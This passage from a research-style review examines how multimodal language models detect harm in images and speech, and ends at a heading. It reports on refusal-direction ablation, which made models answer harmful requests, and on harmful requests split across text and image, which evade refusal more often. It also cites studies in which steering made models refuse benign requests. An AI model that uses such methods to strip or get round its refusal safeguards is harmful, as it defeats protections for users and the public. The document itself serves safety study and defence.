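# Harm recognition for image and audio inputs in multimodal language models

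## How do images and speech enter a language model, and where is harm recognised?

A multimodal language model accepts images, audio or video as well as typed text. Developers usually build one around a text-only chat model already trained, mostly on typed examples, to refuse harmful requests. Harm recognition comes before any refusal. As a model reads a request, the numbers it computes differ between harmful and benign requests, and researchers can measure that difference before the model starts its reply. They disagree about how far the same difference appears when the request is a picture or a recording.

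### One request, four forms

A user can ask for instructions to build a bomb by typing the request, saying it aloud, or sending an image containing only the written request, which researchers call rendered text or typography. The user can also send a photograph of a bomb and type a bland question about how to make the object in the picture. A person would take all four as the same request, but the model receives a different set of numbers for each.

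The typed sentence takes the shortest route into the model. Software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba that handles text, images, audio and video, has a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The model looks up one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors go into the backbone, the text language model at the core of the system.

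A language model's vocabulary has no entries for pictures, so the model needs an encoder to turn a picture into vectors and a projector to map those vectors into the space of the backbone's word vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple example. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, its backbone is the chat model Vicuna, and its projector is a single matrix that multiplies each image vector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and takes in higher-resolution images. LLaVA-1.5 cuts each image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which produces 576 vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The photograph of the bomb therefore adds 576 vectors to the dozen or so from the bland question. The image of the written sentence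 also produces 576, and the model has to read the words from the patches.

Speech goes through an audio encoder. Qwen2.5-Omni converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much sound energy lies at each frequency over time, and its encoder emits one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds, or about 25 per second. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that still feeds the output of separate vision and audio encoders into one text-generating model, though with only 6.25 audio vectors per second. A few speech models also give their language model a written transcript of the speech along with the audio vectors. One is DeSTA2.5, which is among the five models that Foo and Lee (2026) examine in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*.

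In the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), from *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, a picture or recording x becomes

e = P(E(x)),

where E is the encoder and P the projector. The model strings these vectors together with the typed ones into a single sequence, and the backbone processes that sequence with the same machinery throughout.

That machinery is a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-Omni. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Researchers usually read the activation at the last input token, because information from the whole input can reach that position and the model produces the first word of its reply there. The last input token is rarely part of the user's own message, because chat models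 wrap each message in a template that adds fixed markers after the user's words, such as one that opens the assistant's turn.

In mixed cases, an input is explicitly harmful when the typed text itself states the harm, and implicitly harmful when the typed text is neutral and the harm is only in the image or sound, as in the photograph with the bland question.

### What a text-trained backbone can pass on

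Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the backbone would produce the right caption for each image. They then trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about pictures, which text-only OpenAI models had written from captions and object positions. The Qwen Team followed a similar order at a much larger scale. It started from the weights of the text model Qwen2.5, froze them while it trained the image and audio parts, and then unfroze everything and trained on a further 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio, and 100 billion of video with sound.

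It is reasonable to expect refusal to carry over from text to images. The same layers that learned to refuse typed requests also process the picture, and caption training adjusts the picture's vectors so that the language model produces the right words from them. Liu and colleagues compare this first stage to training a tokenizer for pictures. If the vectors for a photograph of a bomb end up near those for the word "bomb", the refusal training could apply to the photograph too.

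In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overlap for everyday concepts. They took the activation for a word in Google's Gemma 3 4B, then adjusted a grey image until its activation at the same layer pointed in the same direction. They asked GPT-5, which was not used in the adjustment, what the image showed. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, and more than 70% of the seasons, in images made using the first layer. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. These figures are a lower bound on the overlap, because some images may have failed only because the adjustment did. But none of the categories concerned harm, and harmfulness is usually a property of a whole request, which makes it much harder to locate than a concept such as a season.

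A projector can do well at captions while placing its vectors in regions that refusal training never covered, because the caption objective does not penalise this. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that mainstream image training adds no safety tuning and contains few toxic samples, so a model's safety on images must come mostly from its backbone. Both they and *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) report image vectors that are far from those of the matching harmful text.

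Text backbones also differ in how much safety they can pass on to a multimodal model. Xu and colleagues gave three image-and-text models, and their text backbones, written descriptions of toxic scenes and measured how often each avoided a toxic response. Each multimodal model stayed within three percentage points of its backbone in every category, so adding vision had not eroded these models' safety on text. But the backbones differed widely. Vicuna-7B avoided a toxic response to between 8% and 39% of the descriptions, depending on the category, and Qwen-7B-Chat to between 36% and 89%. When a model built on Vicuna answers a harmful picture, part of the explanation may be that Vicuna would often have answered a written description of it too.

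### Directions, probes and ablation

To look for harm inside a model, researchers run it on a set of harmful requests and a set of benign ones and compare the activations. Whatever pattern separates the two sets is the harmfulness representation. The simplest summary of it is a difference of averages. Write h(x) for the activation at some chosen layer and position when the model processes request x, and μ(S) for the average of h(x) over a set S. The harmful-minus-benign direction is then

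d = μ(harmful) − μ(benign).

Projecting a new activation onto d gives a number that is high when the activation resembles those of harmful requests. Several papers call d the refusal direction, which presumes that it represents refusal. The sign also differs between papers. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so its direction points from harmful to harmless. The related refused-minus-answered direction uses only harmful requests, and is the average activation over those the model refuses minus the average over those it answers.

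A difference of averages reflects every way the two sets differ, including topic and phrasing. If all the harmful requests mention weapons and the benign ones ask for recipes, d will partly be a weapons direction. Foo and Lee therefore matched each harmful request with a benign one from the same domain, such as a request to write malware with a question about containing it. But the benign prompts came from templates and were still worded differently from the harmful ones, and Foo and Lee decline to call their direction purely one of harmfulness.

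A probe does a similar job by training. It is a small classifier, usually a linear one of the form

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for harmful requests. A probe that does well on requests it has not seen shows that the activation contains information about harm. It does not show that the model uses that information when it decides what to write.

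Ablation tests use. The researcher removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction,

h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂,

where d̂ is d scaled to length one, lets the run continue, and checks whether behaviour changes. The complementary test adds d to the activations of a benign request. Foo and Lee ran probe-style tests and ablations on the same audio model and found that the two can disagree about a layer.

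### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) established the basic result on text in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models of between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed d from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template position after the instruction, and kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal in a validation set. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating d made refusals fall sharply across the models, and adding it to 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse those. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

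Researchers usually measure such behaviour by refusal rate and attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, often computed by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, generally as judged by a second model. The two need not add up to 100%, since garbled, evasive or irrelevant replies may be neither refusals nor harmful. Arditi and colleagues tracked both refusals and harmful content for this reason. When they built the ablation permanently into Qwen 7B, its attack success rate on a standard set of 159 harmful requests rose from 7% to 79%. The rate for Llama-2 7B rose from 0% to only 23% under its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but reached 80% without that prompt. General ability hardly changed.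 The altered Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before.

Later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing capabilities and unclear requests. Steering along any of them has much the same effect, but ablation leaves several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. Neither finding overturns the causal result, but a model that scores low on one particular direction may still have another route to refusal.

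Arditi and colleagues also left open whether their direction represents refusal, harm, danger, or something with no simple name. This matters for images and speech because a low score on d could mean either that the model has not recognised the harm or that it has recognised the harm and is about to answer anyway.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished recognising harm from refusing a request in three text models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. When they deleted the template markers after the user's instruction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models. This suggested that refusal forms largely at those markers.

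So they read activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, focusing on cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the last template token, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama-2, the directions computed at the two positions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

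Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the request could cause harm and telling the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is the strongest evidence in the text literature that the two signals are separate, since one intervention changed whether the model classified the request as harmful and the other mostly changed how readily it refused.

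When text models answer harmful requests, how often they still register the harm varies by model. Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector and applied it to harmful requests that the models had answered. It flagged 94% of them for Llama-2, 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. The effect also depended on the type of attack. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the signal itself indicate a harmless request, while other attacks mainly suppressed refusal. Even with typed text, then, models seem to miss the harm in some of the requests they answer and to register it in others.

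The token position at which a study reads activations therefore affects how its results can be interpreted. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a particular string of characters to a harmful request made a small Qwen model's last-token activation resemble its activation for a harmless request. According to Zhao and colleagues, that position mostly encodes whether the model will comply or refuse, so the resemblance may reflect only that the model is about to comply.

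Behaviour is an even less reliable guide to whether a model has recognised harm. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of surface cues, such as the word "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room, while the harmfulness signal stays low. A model can also recognise harm and still answer, as the Llama-2 figures show. With images and audio, a model may reply "I'm sorry, I can't make out the image" because it cannot interpret the input, but a search for stock phrases will count this as a safety refusal. A model that mistakes a photographed bomb for a lantern and explains how to make a lantern lowers the attack success rate without having recognised any harm.

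## How can one test whether two kinds of input share a harmfulness representation?

A model's replies are a poor guide to what it has recognised, so researchers compare its activations. Harmful pictures and harmful typed requests share a harmfulness representation if the activation pattern that separates harmful typed requests from benign ones also separates harmful pictures from benign ones, and if the model relies on that pattern for both. Researchers can test for this in four ways, from weakest to strongest: measuring how similar the activations for matched inputs are, comparing the directions fitted on each kind of input, applying a probe trained on text to images or speech, and ablating a direction fitted on text while the model processes an image or a recording.

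### From similarity to ablation

The similarity test takes one request in two forms, such as typed and spoken, and computes the cosine between their activations at each layer. Wang and colleagues did this on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with AdvBench-Omni, their conversion of 520 harmful typed requests into other kinds of input. For requests presented whole, as speech or as words drawn in an image, the cosine stayed above 0.85 in most layers. Two activations can be this similar for reasons unrelated to harm, because both carry the same template markers and other common content. Suppose this common part has a length of 20, and a harmful request adds 4 units along a separate harm axis while a benign one adds nothing. The cosine between the harmful and benign activations is then 0.98, yet a probe could easily tell them apart. A low score is also hard to interpret, since a picture may add information about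 colour and layout without changing the harm signal.

Fitting the harmful-minus-benign direction separately on each kind of input removes the common part, because it cancels in the subtraction. Write d_T for the direction fitted on text and d_M for the one fitted on images or speech. Two numbers then describe how they relate, the cosine c and the ratio of lengths ρ:

c = (d_T · d_M) / (‖d_T‖ ‖d_M‖),  ρ = ‖d_M‖ / ‖d_T‖.

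The product ρc, the length ratio times the cosine, is the fraction of the text gap that remains along the text direction. A paper that reports only the cosine omits the length ratio. When Wang and colleagues split a request between typed words and another input, the cosine with the text direction was between 0.73 and 0.86, but the length ratio was only 0.45 to 0.72. They attributed the weaker signal mainly to the shorter gap.

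Whether a cosine similarity counts as high depends on the baseline. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even 0.5 is far above chance. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline to argue that directions for text, image, audio and video inputs are closely aligned in three models, most closely at the final layer. But exceeding chance is weak evidence of a shared harmfulness representation, especially at the final layer. Guo and colleagues fit refused-minus-answered directions, and the final layer's activation directly determines the first word of the reply. Refusals tend to open the same way for every type of input, so these directions could agree even if the model recognized harm in images through a separate mechanism. A modest cosine doesn't establish separate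 mechanisms either, since the distinct refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* had much the same effect when added to a text model's activations.

Applying a text-trained probe to images without adjustment tests whether the boundary learned on text is still in the right place. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small image-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. In the middle layers, the probe was about 90% accurate on typed requests and about 60% accurate on requests with images. It labelled about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

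When a probe trained on text fails on images, a second probe trained on the images helps explain why. If the second probe succeeds, the activations contain information about harm in a form that the text boundary does not capture. If it also fails, a linear probe cannot find the information at that layer and position, although a more flexible classifier might. Zou and colleagues' second probe reached only about 65%, so moving the text boundary would not have made detection work in these models. A probe's accuracy depends on where its boundary sits, whereas its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one, depends only on the order of the scores. A probe can therefore have a perfect AUROC on images and still label every one of them benign.

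Ablation tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Foo and Lee fitted a direction by passing typed prompts straight to the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni, then removed that direction while the full model listened to spoken versions. They measured the model's lean towards refusal at the first word of its reply,

G(x) = log Σ_{t in R} exp z_t(x) − log Σ_{t in C} exp z_t(x),

where z_t(x) is the model's score for opening with t, R is a list of refusal openers such as "Sorry" and C a list of compliant ones such as "Sure". Ablating a speech-fitted direction at layer 16 took the average margin on harmful speech from 6.85 to −0.25. The text-fitted direction reproduced 0.99 of that effect. In the reverse test, the speech-fitted direction reproduced 0.73 of the text direction's effect on typed prompts. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.76, so the cosine alone would have understated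 how much the model's handling of speech depends on the direction it uses for text. Foo and Lee also found that harmful and benign speech were almost perfectly separable at layer 8 (AUROC of at least 0.997), where ablation lowered the margin by just 0.10.

A failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later layers can sometimes restore what the researcher removed. When Foo and Lee ablated the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, although this range includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, designed a neuron-level test to address this problem. They searched for neurons that drive refusal of typed requests, silenced them, and searched again, for three rounds. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, depending on the model. They compared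 each candidate with 300 control neurons, and silenced a neuron by setting it to its average value on safe requests, which simulates an input that looked safe. Setting it to zero might have put the model in a state that no real input produces. They could then silence the neurons they had found using text while the model processed images.

A successful transfer shows that typed and spoken requests, for example, lead to refusal through the same direction, but the model could have recognised the harm separately in each before that point. It is also better evidence about the first word of a reply than about the whole reply. Ablations that shifted the margin by similar amounts turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

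### Offset, shrinkage and change of direction

A text-trained probe can fail on images for three simple geometric reasons, each of which needs a different repair. The image inputs may all be offset by the same amount, which leaves the gap between harmful and benign inputs intact. The gap may shrink but keep its direction. Or it may lie along a different axis.

Consider a model whose activations consist of just two numbers. Benign typed requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (4, 0), so a text-trained probe looks only at the first number and labels a request harmful if it is above 2. Now give the model images:

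| | Benign images | Harmful images | Cosine with text direction | Length ratio | Text-trained probe | Best boundary for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | (−2.5, 3) | (1.5, 3) | 1 | 1 | both benign | first number at −0.5 |
| Shrinkage | (0, 3) | (1.6, 3) | 1 | 0.4 | both benign | first number at 0.8 |
| Change of direction | (0, 3) | (0, 7) | 0 | 1 | both benign | second number at 5 |

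The text-trained probe classifies the average harmful image as benign in all three rows. The cosine between the average harmful image and the average harmful text is little more help, since it is 0.45 under offset and 0.47 under shrinkage. Distinguishing the three cases requires both the cosine and the length ratio.

An offset is the easiest mismatch to repair. Subtracting (−2.5, 3) from every image input, known as re-centring, returns the averages to (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the text boundary works again. If images were instead displaced by (+2.5, 3), benign ones would land at 2.5 on the first axis and the model would refuse them. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found a similar problem. Its text-derived directions transferred to images and video, but misalignment between the input types made models refuse safe requests. Re-centring removed most of these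 refusals but left a small number, which suggests that the misalignment was not purely an offset.

Shrinkage is harder to undo. Subtracting the benign displacement of (0, 3) leaves harmful images at 1.6, still below the boundary. Lowering the boundary to 0.8, or multiplying the first number by 2.5, could separate the average harmful image from the average benign one, but real requests scatter around their averages. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, the text boundary misclassifies about 2% of typed requests, while even the best boundary for the shrunken images misclassifies about 21%. Stretching does not reduce this error, because it stretches the scatter too. It would be a complete repair only if the scatter had shrunk along with the gap. Adding a constant push towards refusal moves harmful and benign images together, so it catches more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless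 ones.

If harmfulness has a different direction for images, adjusting the first number cannot work, because harmful and benign images both score 0 on it. A new probe on the second number separates them perfectly, but the model has learned to refuse based on the first. Someone would have to train it to refuse based on the second number as well, or add a detector that reads the second number and raises the first when it detects harm.

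Ablation can also distinguish some of these cases. Setting the first number to zero lowers the average harmful image from 1.5 or 1.6 to 0 under offset and shrinkage, but changes nothing under a change of direction. A margin like Foo and Lee's would show this difference, but a refusal rate based on these averages would not, because the model refuses none of the images even before ablation.

The example also shows why benign pairs are needed to distinguish an offset from shrinkage. Going from text to image moves the average harmful request by (−2.5, 3) under offset and by (−2.4, 3) under shrinkage, a difference too small to detect in practice. Benign requests move by (−2.5, 3) under offset but by (0, 3) under shrinkage. Suppose a researcher measured only harmful pairs, assumed an offset and subtracted (−2.4, 3) from every image request. If the real change were shrinkage, this would send benign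 images to (2.4, 0), and the model would start refusing them.

Guo and colleagues estimate their displacement from harmful requests alone, 472 of them in several formats, but they avoid this mistake by first removing the part that lies along their refusal direction. In the example, this would leave (0, 3). The right angle between their displacement and the refusal direction therefore results from their method. Subtracting (0, 3) in the two-number model would have no effect on the probe, but the same kind of subtraction in real models lowered attack success rates because it moved activations in later layers towards refusal. The example misses this because it describes only one layer, and a displacement that has no effect on the probe there can still affect what later layers compute.

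### When matched inputs do not match

All of these tests assume that the typed version and the image or audio version differ only in the kind of input, but they usually differ in other ways too.

One way to make a matched pair is to caption the image. Zou and colleagues replaced each image with a description written by a model that was given both the image and the request. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and it may state a danger that a viewer would have to infer from the image. If a probe does better on the captions, the cause could be the change from image to text, or that another model had already interpreted the image.

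Converting text into generated pictures also makes an imperfect test. Wang and colleagues had an image generator illustrate their harmful requests and found that the activations were much less similar to those for the text, with similarity falling from about 0.7 to about 0.6 in the later layers. They attributed this to drift in meaning and instead rendered the words of each request as an image. This preserves the meaning almost perfectly, but it tests something different, since a model that reads rendered words well may still miss the harm in a photograph. The low similarity for generated pictures could also arise because the model processes pictures of harm differently from text, so the score alone cannot show that the generator caused it.

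Changing the wording can introduce a confound. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split each request so that the typed part refers to an object and the image supplies its name, which makes the two parts depend on each other. The model must then identify the object before it can recognise any harm. A weaker harm signal could come from the image or from this extra step, and separating the two would take a typed control with the same split. Foo and Lee were concerned that their speech and text shared too much wording, so they paraphrased the spoken requests so that fewer than 30% of the words overlapped. In a test on 47 clips, the ablation kept 0.75 of its effect, so shared words explain only part of the transfer from text to speech.

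The benign prompts in a comparison need to be chosen just as carefully. When Foo and Lee replaced their templated benign prompts with naturally worded ones and refitted the harm direction, the effect of ablating it at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. They also fitted directions that separated one set of benign prompts from another. Removing these shifted the margin by 0.47 on average, and by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight splits, slightly more than the refitted harm direction. Random directions shifted it by at most 0.02, so they are too easy a control. The refitted effect was still far larger at layer 16 than at layer 8, so the finding about where refusal depends on the harm direction holds up better than the original estimate of the effect's size.

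Topic is the hardest of these confounds to rule out. As Li and colleagues point out, a probe trained on harmful and safe pictures may only learn to spot weapons. They therefore labelled examples by what the model did, keeping harmful requests that it refused and safe requests that it answered. This ties the probe more closely to refusal, but weapons still appear mostly among the harmful examples. It also discards the harmful requests that the model answered, whose explanation is most disputed. The pictures also come from different sources. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, while the safe ones came from three general photo collections. Neurons that Li and colleagues found using these pictures lowered refusals by a median of 17 percentage points on held-out pictures from the same pool. On VISAFE-EVAL, their separate evaluation set, the change was under 4 points in seven of the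 eight models that had any such neurons. They caught the problem by testing on a different source, and a random split of the same data would have missed it.

Li and colleagues paired every image in their detection set with the same neutral question, so that the question could not reveal which images were harmful. If harmful images came with harmful questions, the test would mostly measure whether the model recognizes harm in text.

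### Three directions that papers fit

Papers also disagree about which two groups of inputs to subtract. Wang and colleagues, Foo and Lee, and Zou and colleagues all compare harmful requests with benign ones, though Zou and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. The direction this gives can mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Foo and Lee, like Zou and colleagues, measure it at the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that text models mostly encode whether they will refuse. A smaller harmful-minus-benign gap at that position could therefore mean the model has recognised less harm, or that it has recognised the harm but is less inclined to refuse.

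Guo and colleagues instead use only harmful typed requests, and subtract the average representation of those the model answers from the average of those it refuses. Because both groups are harmful, much of what marks a request as harmful should cancel. The resulting direction is closer to the decision to refuse, but it may still partly reflect harmfulness, since models may refuse the more blatant requests and answer the milder ones. A well-trained model also answers few plainly harmful typed requests, so the average for answered requests may rest on only a few examples. The direction can show that image inputs have moved away from refusal, but not that the model has missed the harm.

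*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) finds a direction from refused to jailbroken requests. A jailbroken request is a harmful one that gets past the model's refusal, here with the help of an image. The paper isolates the part of the image's total shift that lies along this direction, and links it closely to whether the attack succeeds. It concludes that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. The direction alone cannot show that the model recognises the harm, because the refused and jailbroken requests are both harmful. One would also need to check how far the jailbroken requests are from benign ones. And since the direction depends on attacks that worked, a different collection of attacks could give a different direction.

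Results about one of these directions therefore do not carry over to another. An image could leave the harmful-benign gap intact and still push every request away from refusal. Measuring the gap would then show no problem, while measuring the shift away from refusal would show a serious one. The directions are not independent, though. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a text-fitted direction between refused and answered prompts with the shift caused by adding a benign image, and found a positive cosine in all 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, that would happen about 3 times in 100,000. A positive sign does not show how large the overlap is. The audit suggests that the directions overlap because both contrasts follow movement from refusal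 to compliance.

This overlap makes it risky to infer the geometry from a repair that works. Zou and colleagues remove the part of the image-induced shift along their harmful-benign direction, while Guo and colleagues remove everything except the part along their refusal direction. The two repairs remove nearly opposite parts of the shift, yet in Guo and colleagues' tests both lowered the average attack success rate in all three models.

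## Is a harmful request written inside an image treated like typed text?

When a whole harmful request is written in an image, a recent model's activations show nearly the same harm signal as for the typed request, and the model usually refuses. It refuses less reliably when the request is split between typed text and an image. In models from 2023, the signal for text in images looked much weaker, and researchers have not yet separated the possible reasons.

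### One request in eleven forms

Wang and colleagues built AdvBench-Omni to change the form of a request while keeping its meaning. They took 520 harmful typed requests, added 500 benign ones, and put each request into 11 forms, for 11,220 inputs in total. Four forms carry the whole request in one type of input: typed text, black words on a white image, synthetic speech, or a video that shows the words with a blank second at the start and end. The other seven spread the request over two or three types of input, such as typed words with an image.

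They first measured behaviour in two open models that accept all of these inputs, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6. When the whole harmful request came in one type of input, Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 90% of the time. When the request was split across input types, refusals fell to about 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni and about 50% in MiniCPM-o-2.6.

The refusal rates probably include some replies that were not refusals. A second language model judged the replies, and its instructions counted content unrelated to harm as safe, so a reply that was off topic or only described the image would raise the refusal rate. Guo and colleagues avoid this by having a judge first check whether the reply shows that the model understood the request, then counting refusals only among replies that pass. A reply that only repeats the sentence in the image fails. In a sample of 550 replies, their judge agreed with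 human annotators 95.8% of the time. On this stricter count, three other models answered between 82% and 86% of harmful image requests. Those averages cover several image formats, so they do not contradict the 90% refusal rate for rendered text, but they are a reason to treat it with some caution.

Wang and colleagues also compared activations in Qwen2.5-Omni, which doesn't require a judge. For each form of request, they fitted a harmful-minus-benign direction and compared it with the direction for typed requests. The last column below is the product ρc, the share of the harmful-benign gap for typed requests that remains along the typed direction. For split requests, the column gives the widest range that the published cosines and ratios allow.

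| Form of the request | Cosine with text direction | Length ratio | Share of the text gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request as words in an image | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.89 |
| Whole request as speech | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.98 |
| Whole request as words in a video | 0.896 | 0.853 | 0.76 |
| Typed text plus an image, speech or video | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The gap for a request written in an image is about nine-tenths as large as for a typed one, slightly smaller than for speech. Wang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most, on the seven directions. The main axis accounted for about 80% of the variance and mostly separated the long directions of whole requests from the short ones of split requests. The next axis separated text and speech from images and video. Putting words in an image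 therefore still has some effect on the direction, though a small one compared with splitting the request.

The cosine of 0.941 partly reflects how well the model reads text in images. The typed and drawn versions contain the same sentences, so if the model reads the image correctly, any difference in content between the harmful and benign sentences should appear in both versions, whether or not it concerns harm. Wang and colleagues collected their benign requests separately, so the direction probably also reflects topic and phrasing. One could check this by fitting a direction between two harmless topics, once with typed text and once with drawn text, and seeing whether the two directions match as closely.

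### Where the signal drops

To follow the signal through the model, Wang and colleagues scored each activation at every layer by

p(x) = (h(x) − μ(benign)) · d / ‖d‖²,

where d is the direction fitted on typed requests at that layer and μ(benign) is the average activation for typed benign requests. The score is 0 for the average typed benign request and 1 for the average typed harmful one.

Whole requests in any form scored above 0.9 from layer 16 onwards. The score for split requests climbed to about 0.95 over the first 12 layers, dropped sharply, and then recovered only to about 0.7. Wang and colleagues call this "Mid-layer Dissolution".

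The score drops in layers that are important for refusal. Foo and Lee's ablations on Qwen2.5-Omni, described above, had almost no effect at layer 8 and a large one at layer 16. So the model may not yet use this direction to refuse at layer 12, where the score is high, and may start using it at about the layers where the score drops. Wang and colleagues target layers 15 to 17 in OmniSteer, their proposed repair.

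Most of this does not show up in overall similarity. The cosine similarity between the activations for split and typed requests also dips in the middle layers, to about 0.80, but climbs back to about 0.90 in the later ones, so a researcher who looked only at that measure might conclude that the model had recovered.

The score of 0.7 may also overstate the remaining harm signal. The share in the table's last column equals the average score of a form's harmful requests minus the average score of its benign ones. For split requests, it is at most 0.62. If the table and the later layers are comparable, benign split requests must score above 0 on average, so part of the 0.7 is a shift shared by harmful and benign requests. Plotting the benign requests beside the harmful ones would show how large that shift is.

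### How much does shrinkage explain?

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker signal mainly to the length of the direction, which they say accounts for 88.3% of the variance, against 9.8% for its angle. They describe the method as a log-linear decomposition. This makes sense as a way to separate the two, because the share of the gap that remains is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

log(ρc) = log ρ + log c.

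The appendix gives a different formula, which adds the variance in the length of the whole activation to the variance in the cosine between the activation and the text direction. These quantities have different units. A cosine can't exceed 1, but an activation can be any length, so length could dominate because of its scale. Under that formula, the two shares would also have to add up to 100%, but the published ones add up to 98.1%.

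The log-linear version has a complication too. Split requests have both shorter directions and lower cosines, so some of the variance belongs to the two changing together:

Var(log ρc) = Var(log ρ) + Var(log c) + 2 Cov(log ρ, log c).

The published values allow a rough check across the six forms other than typed text. However the cosines and length ratios of the split requests are paired, length alone accounts for roughly half to three-quarters of the variance, and most of the rest comes from the shared term. Shrinkage is still the larger factor, but 88.3% looks too high. The figure also describes differences between forms, so it does not show that the individual requests with the weakest signal were the ones the model answered.

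Wang and colleagues analysed activations only in Qwen2.5-Omni, although they also measured refusals in MiniCPM-o-2.6, which lost far more of them. If shrinkage is the cause, the directions for split requests should be even shorter in MiniCPM-o-2.6, which would be easy to test. Guo and colleagues provide a partial check on three other models: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. Along their refused-minus-answered direction, refused and answered requests became less separated as activations moved further from those for text. This resembles shrinkage, but all the requests they tested are harmful, so it cannot show that the gap between harmful and benign requests narrows.

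Splitting also makes the task harder, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge could simply confuse the model. They reply that the pattern is consistent across combinations of inputs, and that adding the refusal direction back restores refusals. But consistent confusion would also produce a consistent pattern, and a strong enough push towards refusal can make a model refuse requests it has misunderstood.

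The model's responses to benign split requests are more informative. In a separate baseline, it answered 98.3% of those that combined typed text with speech and 98.4% of those that combined it with video, so it could evidently handle the format. Yet it refused only 83.7% and 74.2% of the harmful ones. The image results are harder to interpret because the model answered only 88.8% of the benign requests, and the judge counted replies such as "I can't see the image" as refusals. The judge also checked only whether the model answered normally, so a fluent answer about the wrong thing would pass.

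Splitting a request between typed text and an image can also shrink the gap between harmful and benign requests by giving both similar, neutral typed halves. This removes some of the differences in phrasing that contributed to the gap for typed text, so the harm signal itself may have shrunk less than the length ratio suggests.

### The older result from FigStep

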